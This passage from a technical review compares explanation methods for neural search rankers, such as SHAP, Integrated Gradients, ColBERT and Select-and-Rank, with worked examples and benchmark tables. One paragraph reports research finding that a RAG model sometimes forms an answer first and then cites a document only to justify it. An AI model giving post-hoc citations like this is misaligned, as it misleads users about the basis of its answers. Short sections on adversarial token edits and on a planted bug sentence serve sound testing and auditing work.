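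$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features. Suppose a ranker adds a keyword score and a freshness score. Document A scores 5 for keywords and 1 for freshness, B scores 3 and 2, and C scores 1 and 0, so the order is A, B, C. With keywords alone the order stays the same, and tau is 1. With freshness alone B moves ahead of A, and tau is 0.33. With neither, all documents tie and tau is 0. Adding keywords raises tau by 1 if they come first and by 0.67 if they come after freshness, for an average of 0.83. Adding freshness raises it by 0.33 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes after keywords, for an average of 0.17. The two averages add up to 1, the tau for the full set of features.

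In practice, the method takes replacement values from a sample of other documents. There are far too many feature sets to try them all, so it estimates the average from a sample of them. Users can replace tau with another measure, such as one based only on the top results or on the position of a single document.

Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on two datasets with 46 and 136 features. They estimated reference Shapley values from a much larger sample, and checked how far each method ranked the three most important features from their reference positions. RankingSHAP was off by 0.1 places on average on the smaller dataset and 0.7 on the larger. Averaging ordinary SHAP values over the top five documents gave errors of 2.7 and 24.1 places. The better version of RankLIME, which adapts LIME to lists, was off by 1.2 and 13.2 places.

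However, the reference is an estimate of the same quantity that RankingSHAP estimates. The results show that RankingSHAP computes this quantity accurately and that explanations of individual scores are a poor substitute for it on the larger dataset, but they don't independently show that it is the right measure of importance. Heuss and colleagues' artificial hiring model gives some separate evidence, because its rules were known. When they added a strong candidate from a university that the model discriminated against, only RankingSHAP gave the university more importance than in an ordinary list. All of these tests used numerical features, and the researchers name the amount of computation required as a limitation, especially with many features.

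### Gradients and attention

If the ranker's internals are available, gradients show how the score responds to a small change in each part of the input. A gradient at the actual input can be misleading over larger distances, so Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x^0$, which should contain no information, to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial s\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

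If a score is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, the gradient with respect to each input is 1. The two gradients add up to 2, although the score is 1. Along the path from a baseline of (0, 0), each gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so the two contributions add up to the score. For text, the inputs are the numbers in the token embeddings, and a token's share of the score is the sum of the contributions of its numbers.

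The baseline is a choice, because no text is obviously free of information. In 2019, Fernando and colleagues applied DeepSHAP, a related method that passes contributions backwards through the network, to neural rankers and tried several baseline documents. The explanations changed with the baseline, and the most important words largely matched those from LIME for only some baselines.

Using attention weights as explanations takes less extra computation, since a transformer computes them anyway, but they may not reliably show which words matter to the ranking. Anand and colleagues report that Qiao and colleagues found a BERT ranker gave common words such as "the" as much attention as other words, although removing the common words didn't seem to affect its performance. The markers that separate query and document received the most attention, and removing them lowered performance considerably.

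Zhan and colleagues then compared attention with Integrated Gradients on a BERT cross-encoder and found a negative correlation. They suspected that the model puts spare attention on markers and full stops, which carry little information about relevance. The result is evidence against attention only to the extent that the gradient explanations were good. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* notes that the study used padding tokens, which normally fill empty space after a text, as the baseline. Later tests on other models suggest that padding is a poor baseline.

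### A comparison on two dense retrievers

Randl and colleagues ran those tests for RAG-E, their toolkit for explaining systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. They explained the scores of two dense retrievers, DRAGON (110 million parameters) and Arctic Embed 2 (568 million). The tests used 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web questions and passages, with five randomly chosen passages per query.

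To measure faithfulness, they masked a passage's tokens one at a time and tracked how far the score moved. They did this twice, starting first with the token the explanation rated most important and then with the one it rated least important. If the explanation is faithful, the score changes early in the first run and late in the second. They measured faithfulness as the difference between the average changes in the two runs.

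Suppose a passage has three words that contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a score of 1. Masking them from most to least important lowers the score by a total of 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.0, an average of 0.83. The reverse order gives 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, an average of 0.50. The difference of 0.33 is the best possible result for this passage. Ordering the words at random would give an average difference of 0. Because the best possible value depends on the model, the two columns below can't be compared.

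| Method | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient | 0.21 | −0.18 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Gradient of attention weights | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word baseline | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The best methods clearly beat a random order on both models. Plain gradients did worse than random on Arctic Embed 2, so they tended to rate the less important tokens higher. Attention combined with gradients did well, which suggests that the problem in the older studies came partly from using the raw weights.

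Integrated Gradients came first or tied for first, but only with the right baseline, the input that replaces the passage's tokens. Randl and colleagues tried four: zeros, the mask token, the padding token, and the unknown-word token. The unknown-word token gave the best result for both retrievers. They suggest this is because the model treats padding as empty space outside the text but tries to infer a meaning for an unknown word. With padding, which the method's inventors had recommended, Integrated Gradients would have ranked below LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, on both models.

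These differences are small, and the test slightly disadvantaged LIME and KernelSHAP. To limit the running time, the researchers grouped tokens so that no passage had more than 63 parts, which makes explanations of longer passages coarser. The measure also combines masking the most important tokens first, which resembles a comprehensiveness test, with masking the least important first, which resembles a sufficiency test. Shanklin and colleagues showed that these two can conflict, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.04 on the combined measure is not a reason to prefer one method for every purpose.

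Randl and colleagues also checked whether the contributions added up to the score difference. An exact integral would need infinitely many steps, and with 100 steps the sum was between 94% and 99% of the difference on average. They tested faithfulness only on passages, because masking one word of a short query can change the query's whole meaning, but they expect the results to carry over to queries.

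They then used the explanations to argue that dense retrievers still rely heavily on matching keywords. Nouns and names made up over 70% of the most important words for Arctic Embed 2 and about half for DRAGON. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the more important half of the document tokens included 99% of the query words for DRAGON but only 30% for Arctic Embed 2, so the evidence for keyword matching is much stronger for DRAGON.

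### Splitting a similarity into token pairs

The explanations in RAG-E give each document token a number while the query stays fixed, so they show that "key" mattered in snippet B but not which word of the query it matched. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) presents a method that gives a number to every pair of tokens, one from each text. It applies to Siamese encoders, which use the same network to embed both texts. Of the post-hoc methods, it is the best argument for explaining a dense retriever without replacing it, because the numbers provably add up to the retriever's score.

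The method splits each text's embedding into one part per token. Since the score is the dot product of the two embeddings, it equals the sum of the dot products of all pairs of parts. Suppose the query is "overwrite keys" and the document is "update key", with embeddings of just two numbers. If "overwrite" contributes (0.8, 0) and "keys" contributes (0, 0.5), the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.5). If "update" contributes (0.7, 0.1) and "key" contributes (−0.2, 0.7), the document's is (0.5, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.80, and it splits up like this:

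| | update | key |
|---|---|---|
| overwrite | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| keys | 0.05 | 0.35 |

To find the parts, the method extends Integrated Gradients. For a text $a$ and a reference text $r_a$, it averages the derivatives of the whole embedding along the path between them. The result is a matrix $J_a$, which Möller and colleagues call an integrated Jacobian. It satisfies $\mathbf{e}(a)-\mathbf{e}(r_a)=J_a(a-r_a)$, where $\mathbf{e}$ is the encoder. If the references have an embedding of zero, the score is exactly

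$$s=\mathbf{e}(a)^\top\mathbf{e}(b)=\sum_{i,j}(a-r_a)_i\,(J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

and adding up the terms that belong to the same two tokens gives a table like the one above.

Ordinary encoders don't give any text an embedding of zero, so Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from all others. They also replace the cosine, which is undefined for a zero vector, with the dot product, and then train the adjusted model further. They tested the adjusted models on a sentence similarity benchmark, measuring the correlation between the models' scores and human ratings. The best adjusted model reached 85.9 out of 100, 1.7 points below its standard counterpart. Another base model, which had no earlier training on sentence similarity, lost 8.4 points.

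Both of these comparisons use the cosine, but the contributions add up to the dot product, for which the best adjusted model reached only 82.6. Dividing each contribution by the lengths of the two embeddings makes the contributions add up to the cosine, but then nothing explains the lengths. The benchmark also doesn't involve search, so the effect on ranking quality could be different.

The sum is accurate only if the method uses enough steps along the path. For the best model, the researchers could not get accurate results for the input tokens even with 2,500 steps, while for a different model the same number of steps left an error of about 0.01. They did get accurate results at the best model's ninth layer, where 50 steps left an average error of 0.005. But at that layer each token's vector also contains information from the tokens around it, so the contribution of a pair such as "overwrite"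 and "update" may partly come from neighbouring words.

The full table can also be too large to read. In 1,000 test pairs of texts, the largest 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because many contributions are negative and cancel others. The researchers had to include at least 78% of the token pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points, which is about 176 of 225 numbers for two texts of 15 tokens each. Showing only the few strongest pairs, as most users would want, can therefore misrepresent the score even though the full table is exact.

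*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives that work on unmodified models. One approximates the same method, and according to the paper its contributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. The other, BiLRP, replaces the averaged derivatives with rules that pass relevance backwards through each layer. For embeddings of 768 numbers, both kinds of explanation require at least 1,536 backward passes through the network for a single pair of texts, so a system could explain a few results on request but not every candidate.

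### Language models that state their reasons

A language model that reranks documents can also write a reason for each decision. Before such rerankers, researchers trained separate models to write explanations. GenEx, for example, takes a query and a document and produces a few words about why the document is relevant. Anand and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that such text helps people find relevant documents faster and more accurately. But GenEx receives no information about the ranker, so it would give the same reason for a document whether it was ranked 1st or 50th.

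When one language model both ranks and explains, the explanation comes from the same network as the ranking, but that doesn't make it accurate. The most relevant evidence comes from neighbouring tasks such as entity resolution, where a model decides whether two records describe the same thing, much as a ranker judges whether a document matches a query. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested explanations of these decisions, including some that proposed a change to a record that should reverse the decision. Such changes worked at rates of 0.63 to 0.81 when they came from the models' own explanations, and 0.82 to 1 when they came from post-hoc methods or hybrids of the two. The models' own explanations were also less consistent between whole fields and individual tokens, especially for smaller models. Post-hoc methods have an advantage on the reversal test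 if they can rerun the model until they find a change that works, but anyone checking a model's stated reason can rerun it too.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examined citations, another kind of stated reason. The researchers suspected that a model sometimes forms an answer first and then selects a document to support it. They tested Command R+, a language model that cites retrieved documents, and treated a citation as a sign of this behaviour if the cited document contained the relevant statement only by chance. They found such cases and suspect that the behaviour is common. However, the test assumes that the model didn't take the statement from that document, which it could have done.

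For rankers, the most direct check is to edit a document and rank it again. Some researchers use such edits as explanations. Raval and Verma searched for the smallest changes that would lower a top result's rank, and Wang and colleagues found that adding or replacing a few tokens could greatly change a document's position in a BERT ranking. These explanations are easy to verify because anyone with access to the ranker can repeat the edit. However, the edit may be an odd string of tokens that no real document contains, and it doesn't show how the ranker used the rest of the text.

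### Keeping the tool when the model changes

The main practical argument for post-hoc methods is that they don't depend on one design. Randl and colleagues object to interpretable rankers because they consider committing to a single architecture "not future-proof". Older post-hoc methods have indeed worked on newer retrievers. LIME, introduced in 2016, came close to the best results on both retrievers in RAG-E ten years later. Singh and Anand introduced intent modelling for the neural rankers of 2018, and Saha and colleagues applied it in 2025 to a dense retriever with a quite different design. Gradient methods need more access to the model but still work on any differentiable model. As Opitz and colleagues point out, they also place no constraints on training, so a system can keep its compact embeddings and fast index.

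An explanation method that is faithful on one retrieval model may not be faithful on another, even if it is easy to apply to both. Plain gradients scored 0.21 on DRAGON and −0.18 on Arctic Embed 2. The gradient of attention weights tied for the best result on DRAGON but fell behind LIME on Arctic Embed 2. A team that replaces its retriever can keep its explanation software, but it has to repeat the faithfulness tests and may need to choose a new baseline.

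Madsen and colleagues make the more basic objection that ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions and doesn't produce readable parts that the prediction depends on, so nothing guarantees that a post-hoc method will succeed. They add that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, because many equally accurate models may rely on different things. This second point also applies to built-in explanations. It matters more for learning what makes documents relevant in general than for finding out why one particular ranker made a mistake.

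Opitz and colleagues accept that no method is certain to be faithful, and recommend treating each one as separate evidence about how a model behaves. In their example, several kinds of analysis, including token-pair attributions, suggested that similarity models give too little weight to negation words like "not". Weller and colleagues tested this directly by having retrieval models rank documents that differed only in a negation, and most of the models did no better than chance. Combining attribution with a direct test would also work for snippet A, where the word "not" in `if key not in base` protects the old values. If an attribution method gives that word almost no weight, a developer can delete it, score the snippet again and check whether the score changes.

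## Scores built as sums of visible parts

The simplest way to build an explanation into a score is to make the score a sum and show its parts. BM25 adds one part for each matching word, calculated with a fixed formula. Newer models learn the parts from data, which improves the ranking but can make each part harder to understand.

### One function per feature

Many search systems rank documents by numerical features, such as a BM25 score, a click count or the distance to the user. A generalized additive model (GAM) learns a separate function for each feature and adds up the results:

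$$s(q,d)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$. Suppose a search engine scores hotels on relevance, distance and price. One hotel gets 1.2 for relevance, 0.5 for distance and −0.3 for price, a total of 1.4. Another gets 1.0, 0.9 and −0.1, a total of 1.8. The second hotel leads by 0.4 because its advantages in distance (0.4) and price (0.2) outweigh its disadvantage in relevance (0.2).

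*Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapts GAMs to ranking. In its model, Neural RankGAM, each function is a small neural network. Each network has only one input, so a developer can plot it as a curve and read off how much any input value contributes to the score.

Some features, such as the user's region, describe the user or the query instead of the document. Zhuang and colleagues use these features to weight the other terms, because a separate term for them would add the same amount to every document in the list and leave the ranking unchanged. Distance, for example, could count for more in a search for hotels than in a search for convention centres. On data from the Chrome Web Store, the weights raised nDCG@10 from 38.9 to 42.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. This measure compares the top ten results with the best possible order,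 taking degrees of relevance into account.

How easy the curves are to interpret also depends on the training, which affects whether a curve's range of values reflects how much its feature matters. When Zhuang and colleagues trained the model to put documents in the right order, features with wider-ranging curves tended to matter more to the quality of the ranking. This was not reliably true when they trained it to predict relevance labels.

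People can always see how the functions add up to the score, but they may not understand each function. A curve shows how the model uses a feature but doesn't explain why, and it is only useful to someone who knows what the feature means. One public dataset in the study has up to 700 features per document, and Yahoo, which released it, does not disclose what they are. The same problem arises if a feature is the output of a dense retriever.

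### Adding selected pairs of features

A sum of single-feature functions cannot express that a hotel's low price matters only if the hotel is close enough. On WEB30K, a web search dataset with 136 features, Neural RankGAM reached an nDCG@10 of 45.1, compared with 47.3 for a neural network that could combine features freely.

Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022), in *ILMART*, allow a limited number of combinations:

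$$s(q,d)=\sum_j \tau_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)}\tau_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each $\tau$ is a set of decision trees. ILMART first learns trees that use one feature each. It then selects up to 50 feature pairs by growing small trees that use two features each and recording which pairs they use. It discards these trees and learns new ones for the selected pairs.

The finished model for WEB30K has 1,365 trees, too many to read one by one. The trees for each feature add up to one curve, and those for each pair of features add up to one heat map, so the whole model can be shown as 79 curves and 46 heat maps. In *Explaining Learning to Rank Methods to Improve Them*, Veneri (2023) considers such a model more explainable when it has fewer functions. By that standard, 125 plots is still a lot, although ILMART automatically dropped 57 of the 136 features.

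Lucchese and colleagues compared several models on WEB30K:

| Model | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Neural RankGAM | 45.7 |
| ILMART without pairs | 47.1 |
| ILMART with 46 pairs | 49.6 |
| LambdaMART (trees without restrictions) | about 52 |

Neural RankGAM and ILMART without feature pairs are equally restricted, since both add up single-feature functions. The 1.3-point difference between them comes from how the functions are learned, not from a difference in interpretability. Adding pairs gains another 2.5 points, which leaves ILMART about 2.5 points below the unrestricted model. The first few pairs helped most and later ones added little, so on this dataset the restriction lowers ranking quality, contrary to what Rudin would expect.

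### ColBERT's sum of best matches

GAMs need hand-designed numerical features, while ColBERT computes its score directly from the text, as a sum with one term for each query token (a word or piece of a word). Khattab and Zaharia (2020) designed ColBERT mainly to be faster than a cross-encoder, but its score is also easier to separate into parts.

BERT encodes the query and the document separately and produces an embedding for every token. ColBERT shortens each embedding to 128 numbers and scales it to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. For each query token, the model takes the highest similarity to any document token, and then it adds up these maxima:

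$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le n}\mathbf{q}_i^\top\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the embeddings of query token $i$ and document token $j$. *ColBERTv2* (2021), a later version that needs less storage, keeps this formula and describes it as aligning each query token with the most relevant passage token.

Suppose the query is "overwrite keys", the document is "update existing key", and each word is one token. The similarities could be:

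| | update | existing | key |
|---|---|---|---|
| overwrite | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| keys | 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.8** |

The highest value in the first row is 0.9 and the highest in the second is 0.8, so the score is 1.7. A user would see two links:

```
overwrite  →  update    0.9
keys       →  key       0.8
                score   1.7
```

These two numbers add up exactly to the score, because the score doesn't include the other four similarities. That is a big advantage over the token-pair tables of Möller and colleagues, which can mislead users who see only the strongest pairs.

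However, removing a matching word from the document can lower the score by less than the link's value. If "key" disappeared and the other embeddings stayed the same, "keys" would match "existing" at 0.4 instead, so the score would fall by 0.4, not 0.8.

The formula also links every query token to a document token, even if the document contains nothing suitable, because one of the similarities is always the highest. Users have to judge whether a similarity of 0.4 is a match. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which describes a ColBERT model for Turkish, points out that document tokens without a counterpart in the query do not lower the score. In snippet A, the word "not" in `if key not in base` can therefore lower the score only by changing the embeddings of the tokens around it.

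### The maximum against the average

Khattab and Zaharia tested whether taking the maximum mattered by training a version that averaged the similarities instead. In the example, "overwrite" would then contribute 0.4 and "keys" 0.5, and all six similarities would affect the score. To save computation, they compared models with only five of BERT's twelve layers. The averaging version ranked passages less well, so in this test taking the maximum gave both the better ranking and the shorter explanation.

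Using only the best match for each query token does not always give the best results, though. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) averaged the four highest similarities for each query token in a small model of this type. This raised nDCG@10 slightly, from 21.4 to 21.7, on BRIGHT, a benchmark of search questions that require reasoning. The score would still be a readable sum, but each query token would be linked to four document tokens instead of one.

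Khattab and Zaharia also compared the full ColBERT with a BERT cross-encoder of the same size that they had trained similarly. Both models reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages for each of about 7,000 web queries from MS MARCO. The MRR over the top ten results was 0.360 for the cross-encoder, 0.349 for ColBERT and 0.167 for BM25. Reranking took the cross-encoder 10.7 seconds per query and ColBERT 0.06 seconds.

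This comparison measures the effectiveness lost to interpretability much more fairly than a comparison of BERT with BM25. The loss is small, although only the final step of ColBERT is interpretable.

### Exact matches, rare terms and stop words

Because ColBERT's score is an explicit sum, researchers can remove a query word's terms and see how the ranking changes. In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) did this for 400 queries, using passages retrieved by BM25. They measured agreement between the old and new rankings with a variant of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the list. Removing a rare word tended to change the ranking more than removing a common one (the correlation between rarity and agreement was −0.4). ColBERT thus learned something like BM25's rarity weight, although its formula doesn't contain one. Part of the effect may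 come from how BERT splits words, since rare words tend to have more pieces and each piece adds its own term.

Formal and colleagues compared a query word's similarity to its best match when that match is the same word and when it is a different word. The difference was larger for rarer words, with a correlation of 0.67. For the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the difference was 1.62 for "hypertrophy", 1.14 for "ventricular" and 0.11 for "of". (The values can exceed 1 because they add up the pieces of a word.) So ColBERT can match synonyms, but for rare terms it scores the exact word much higher.

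Common words can match words other than themselves. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the best match for "of" was usually "shingles". In "when did family feud come out?", which asks about a television show, "come" matched words outside the query 97% of the time, including "july", "landing" and "released". Formal and colleagues suggest that common words take much of their meaning from the words around them. This makes some links hard for users to interpret. The link from "of" to "shingles" is probably a second contribution from the disease name, but it looks like a mistake because it is attributed to "of".

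Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models*, measured how much different kinds of tokens contribute to ColBERT's scores for relevant passages. Tokens that appeared in both the query and the passage accounted for 69.1% of the score, and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") accounted for 25.7%. The first tenth of a passage contributed about 34% of the score and the last tenth about 2%. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to writers putting important words first.

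They conclude that ColBERT behaves much like traditional keyword models. That is fair for exact matches, but stop words contribute a quarter of ColBERT's score, while BM25 almost ignores them. Their influence on the ranking may be smaller than a quarter, since they may add much the same amount to every candidate's score.

### From word pieces to whole words

BERT splits words that are not in its vocabulary into pieces. In the query "does doxycycline contain sulfa", it splits "doxycycline" into "do", "xy", "cy", "cl" and "ine", and "sulfa" into "sul" and "fa". A ColBERT user would see separate links for "xy" and "cy", which mean nothing on their own. "Doxycycline" would also add five terms to the sum, while "contain" would add one.

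ColBERTer, which Hofstätter, Khattab and colleagues (2022) present in *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer*, averages the embeddings of a word's pieces, so the query has four terms, each with a readable label. It also merges repeated words and different forms of the same word. This reduces the average MS MARCO passage from 77 embeddings to 43. A learned filter that drops unimportant words reduces it to 31. The MRR was 0.387 with and without the filter.

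Merging repeated words has a drawback for code search. Snippet A contains `key` three times, and ColBERTer would store one embedding for all three, so a link to `key` could no longer show which line matched.

ColBERTer's word scores are also only part of its total. The model adds a second similarity, between one embedding of the whole query and one of the whole passage:

$$s(q,d)=\lambda\,s_{\text{whole}}(q,d)+(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{words}}(q,d)$$

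The weight $\lambda$ is learned. Like any dense retriever's score, $s_{\text{whole}}$ has no readable parts. Hofstätter and colleagues measured each component's contribution in two compressed versions that match only identical words. The larger version had an MRR of 0.375 with both components, 0.326 with the whole-text similarity alone and 0.131 with the word scores alone. BM25 reached 0.194 on the same queries.

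The word scores might do better if trained alone, since the components were trained to work together, and the main version of ColBERTer, which can also match synonyms, was not tested this way. Still, in the compressed versions, the opaque whole-text similarity clearly accounts for most of the ranking quality. A display that highlights the matching words and their scores would therefore be misleading unless it also showed that similarity separately.

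### Learned weights for query tokens

ColBERT's formula treats all query tokens equally. A token can gain influence only through its similarities, for example by matching some documents much better than others. *ColBERT-Att* (2026) proposes to add explicit weights based on attention. Abdallah and colleagues instead learn a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each query token from its embedding:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\max_{1\le j\le n}\mathbf{q}_i^\top\mathbf{d}_j$$

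If "overwrite" had a weight of 0.5 and "keys" a weight of 0.4, the score in the example would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.77. The display would need one more column, but the sum would be just as easy to check.

The component that computes the weights has only 129 parameters, and Abdallah and colleagues trained it in about twelve minutes while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It raised the average nDCG@10 on BRIGHT from 19.6 to 21.4, but the gain was very uneven. The score on LeetCode programming problems rose from 17.4 to 30.0, while the score on questions about Pony, a little-used programming language, fell from 22.8 to 19.3. On a set of ordinary search tasks, the average fell from 60.9 to 60.0.

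The meaning of the weights is less clear. They have almost no correlation with rarity (−0.02), and weighting tokens by rarity instead gave a smaller improvement, to 20.1. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that the model emphasises tokens that mark the intent of a query, but their examples support this only in part. In a question about Hadley cells (a pattern of air circulation) in Jupiter's atmosphere, "What" and "to" had weights of 1.00, while "Hadley" had 0.49 and "Jupiter" 0.52. However, only three tokens in the five queries they inspected had weights above 0.90, and one of these was the noun "map".

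A short list of the highest-weighted tokens would also omit much of what produced the ranking, which depends on many moderately weighted tokens. Setting all weights below 0.95 to zero lowered the average score on ten of BRIGHT's twelve parts from 20.2 to 16.0.

### Padding and phrases

The example with a score of 1.7 leaves out the padding used in the original ColBERT. Khattab and Zaharia pad every query shorter than 32 tokens to that length with copies of BERT's mask token. BERT gives each copy an embedding that depends on the query, and each copy adds its best match to the sum. For a query of two tokens, the other 30 terms come from padding and special markers. Khattab and Zaharia intend the padding to let the model add related terms or emphasise existing ones, but a user would see document tokens matched to mask tokens, which don't correspond to any word the user typed.

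Padding affects results. *Video-ColBERT* (2025) applies the method to searching for videos with text, and reports that the correct video came first for 46.0% of queries when padded with "@" and 48.1% with "!". According to *JaColBERTv2.5* (2024), which describes a Japanese version, padding tokens sometimes act as weights for other terms, but researchers have not studied their exact effect enough. The Japanese model still adds at least eight to every query.

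Hofstätter and colleagues left padding out of ColBERTer because it is hard to explain to users what each padding token stands for. This may reduce retrieval quality only slightly. Khattab and Zaharia saw a noticeable drop without padding in their five-layer model, but the full-size version that Formal and colleagues trained without padding, query markers or document markers had an MRR of 0.343, compared with 0.349 for the original. That seems an acceptable loss for a system that is supposed to explain its scores.

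Removing padding and merging word pieces still leaves an explanation made of single words, but a requirement often takes several words to state. For example, every word of the requirement "overwrite existing keys" has an exact match in the comment "overwrite the log file, then list the existing keys", but the program this comment describes doesn't overwrite any keys. The embeddings may reflect some of this difference from context, but ColBERT's sum has no term for the phrase as a whole. A user who sees three strong links must still check whether they belong together, whereas a model that matches whole concepts, such as XSearch, gives the requirement a single number.

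## Scoring only selected or aligned passages

A model can select a few sentences or passages from a document and compute the relevance score from those alone, instead of adding up matches between words. The selected text, known as a rationale, serves as the explanation. Users can read whole statements rather than separate word links.

### Selecting sentences before ranking

Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, present a model of this kind called Select-and-Rank. A small selector first scores every sentence in the document for relevance to the query. The simpler of their two selectors averages the token embeddings of the query and of each sentence, passes the averages through a single network layer, and takes the dot product. The k highest-scoring sentences then go in their original order to the ranker, a BERT cross-encoder, which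 computes the document's score from the query and these sentences alone.

The selected sentences can expose a mistake immediately. For the query "how long to hold bow in yoga", one version of the model gave fifth place to a document whose top sentence was about pulling a hunting bow.

Training the selector is difficult because the data have relevance labels only for documents, not for sentences. Neural networks normally learn through small parameter changes that improve the final result, but choosing the top k sentences prevents this. If k is 20 and a sentence ranks 25th, raising its score slightly leaves it unselected and the ranker's output unchanged, so there is no training signal for whether the sentence should score higher.

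Leonhardt and colleagues solve this with a method called Gumbel-Softmax. It first adds random noise to the logarithm of each sentence's weight. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each sentence comes out on top with a probability proportional to its weight. Sentences with weights of 6, 3 and 1 would win 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the model tries out different sentences during training. The method then replaces the single winner with shares:

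$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log w_i+g_i)/t\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log w_j+g_j)/t\big)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of sentence $i$, $g_i$ is the noise, and $t$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 give shares of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A lower temperature moves the largest share closer to 1. The shares change smoothly with the weights, so gradient-based training can adjust the weights. To select k sentences, the method repeats this step k times and adds up the shares. Before each repeat, it lowers the scores of sentences that already have a large share.

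The model passes the selected sentences to the ranker unchanged, because multiplying them by their shares would distort the text. It uses the shares only to calculate the training updates. After training, it drops the noise and takes the top k sentences.

### How much accuracy selection costs

Leonhardt and colleagues mostly set k to 20, because about half the sentences in their collections had fewer than 25 tokens and BERT accepts at most 512. They compared Select-and-Rank with other BERT rankers on three collections, using 43, 50 and 200 queries. The table gives nDCG@20:

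| Text that BERT scores | TREC-DL | Core17 | ClueWeb09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random sentences | 0.492 | 0.345 | 0.236 |
| Start of the document, up to 512 tokens | 0.581 | 0.419 | 0.313 |
| Up to 30 passages, separately (Doc-Labeled) | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.284 |
| Document and its sentences, separately (BERT-3S) | 0.519 | 0.406 | 0.306 |
| 20 selected sentences (Select-and-Rank, simpler selector) | 0.597 | 0.411 | 0.303 |

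Select-and-Rank had the best result on TREC-DL but not on the other two collections, and its lead over a BERT model that read only the start of each document was not statistically significant. For over 90% of the query-document pairs in TREC-DL, Select-and-Rank selected some text that this BERT model could not see. Since the two models still did about equally well, Leonhardt and colleagues infer that documents often repeat the relevant information. The selected sentences may therefore be sufficient without being comprehensive.

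With shorter inputs on TREC-DL, selecting 10 of a document's first 20 sentences gave an nDCG@20 of 0.569, while cutting the input to 256 tokens gave 0.363. The second score is below the 0.487 of the keyword ranking that supplied the candidates, so the ranker may have performed poorly on unusually short inputs. If so, the comparison overstates the benefit of selection.

Stronger evidence comes from a model that selects passages to save time. Hofstätter, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Intra-Document Cascading*, describe IDCM, which divides a document into overlapping windows of 64 tokens. A fast network picks a few of these passages, and a small version of BERT scores each one separately. The document's score is a weighted sum of the three highest passage scores. The researchers trained the fast network to pick the passages that BERT would score highest. They then compared different selections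 using the same trained BERT:

| Passages that BERT scores | TREC-DL, nDCG@10 | MS MARCO, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| All (up to 40) | 0.688 | 0.450 |
| 4 selected | 0.688 | 0.446 |
| 3 selected | 0.671 | 0.438 |
| First 3 | 0.638 | 0.394 |

With four passages, selection barely reduced accuracy and made the model more than four times faster. The selector didn't have to match BERT's choices exactly. It found between 60% and 85% of BERT's top three passages, depending on how many it could pick.

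On the same 43 TREC-DL queries, Select-and-Rank's nDCG@10 was 0.646. The gap of 0.04 between the two studies suggests that the rankers in Leonhardt and colleagues' comparison were not the strongest available. It doesn't measure how much selecting sentences reduces ranking quality, because the studies used different candidate documents and trained BERT differently.

Although Hofstätter and colleagues designed IDCM for speed, its score is easier to break down into parts than Select-and-Rank's. A user could see three passage scores and the weights that combine them, whereas Select-and-Rank's ranker processes all 20 sentences together and returns one number.

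### Using the selected text

Leonhardt and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether documents were relevant to a query, showing them either the full document or 5, 10 or 15 selected sentences. Accuracy was roughly the same in every condition, peaking at 15 sentences, and participants were faster with shorter texts. The researchers present this as evidence of faithfulness, but it only shows that the selections are useful summaries.

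In another test, they added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to every relevant document in the training and test data. The ranker learned to rely on it and put a relevant document first for every test query. The selector gave this sentence its highest score in nearly all relevant documents, so anyone who looked at a few explanations would have found the problem.

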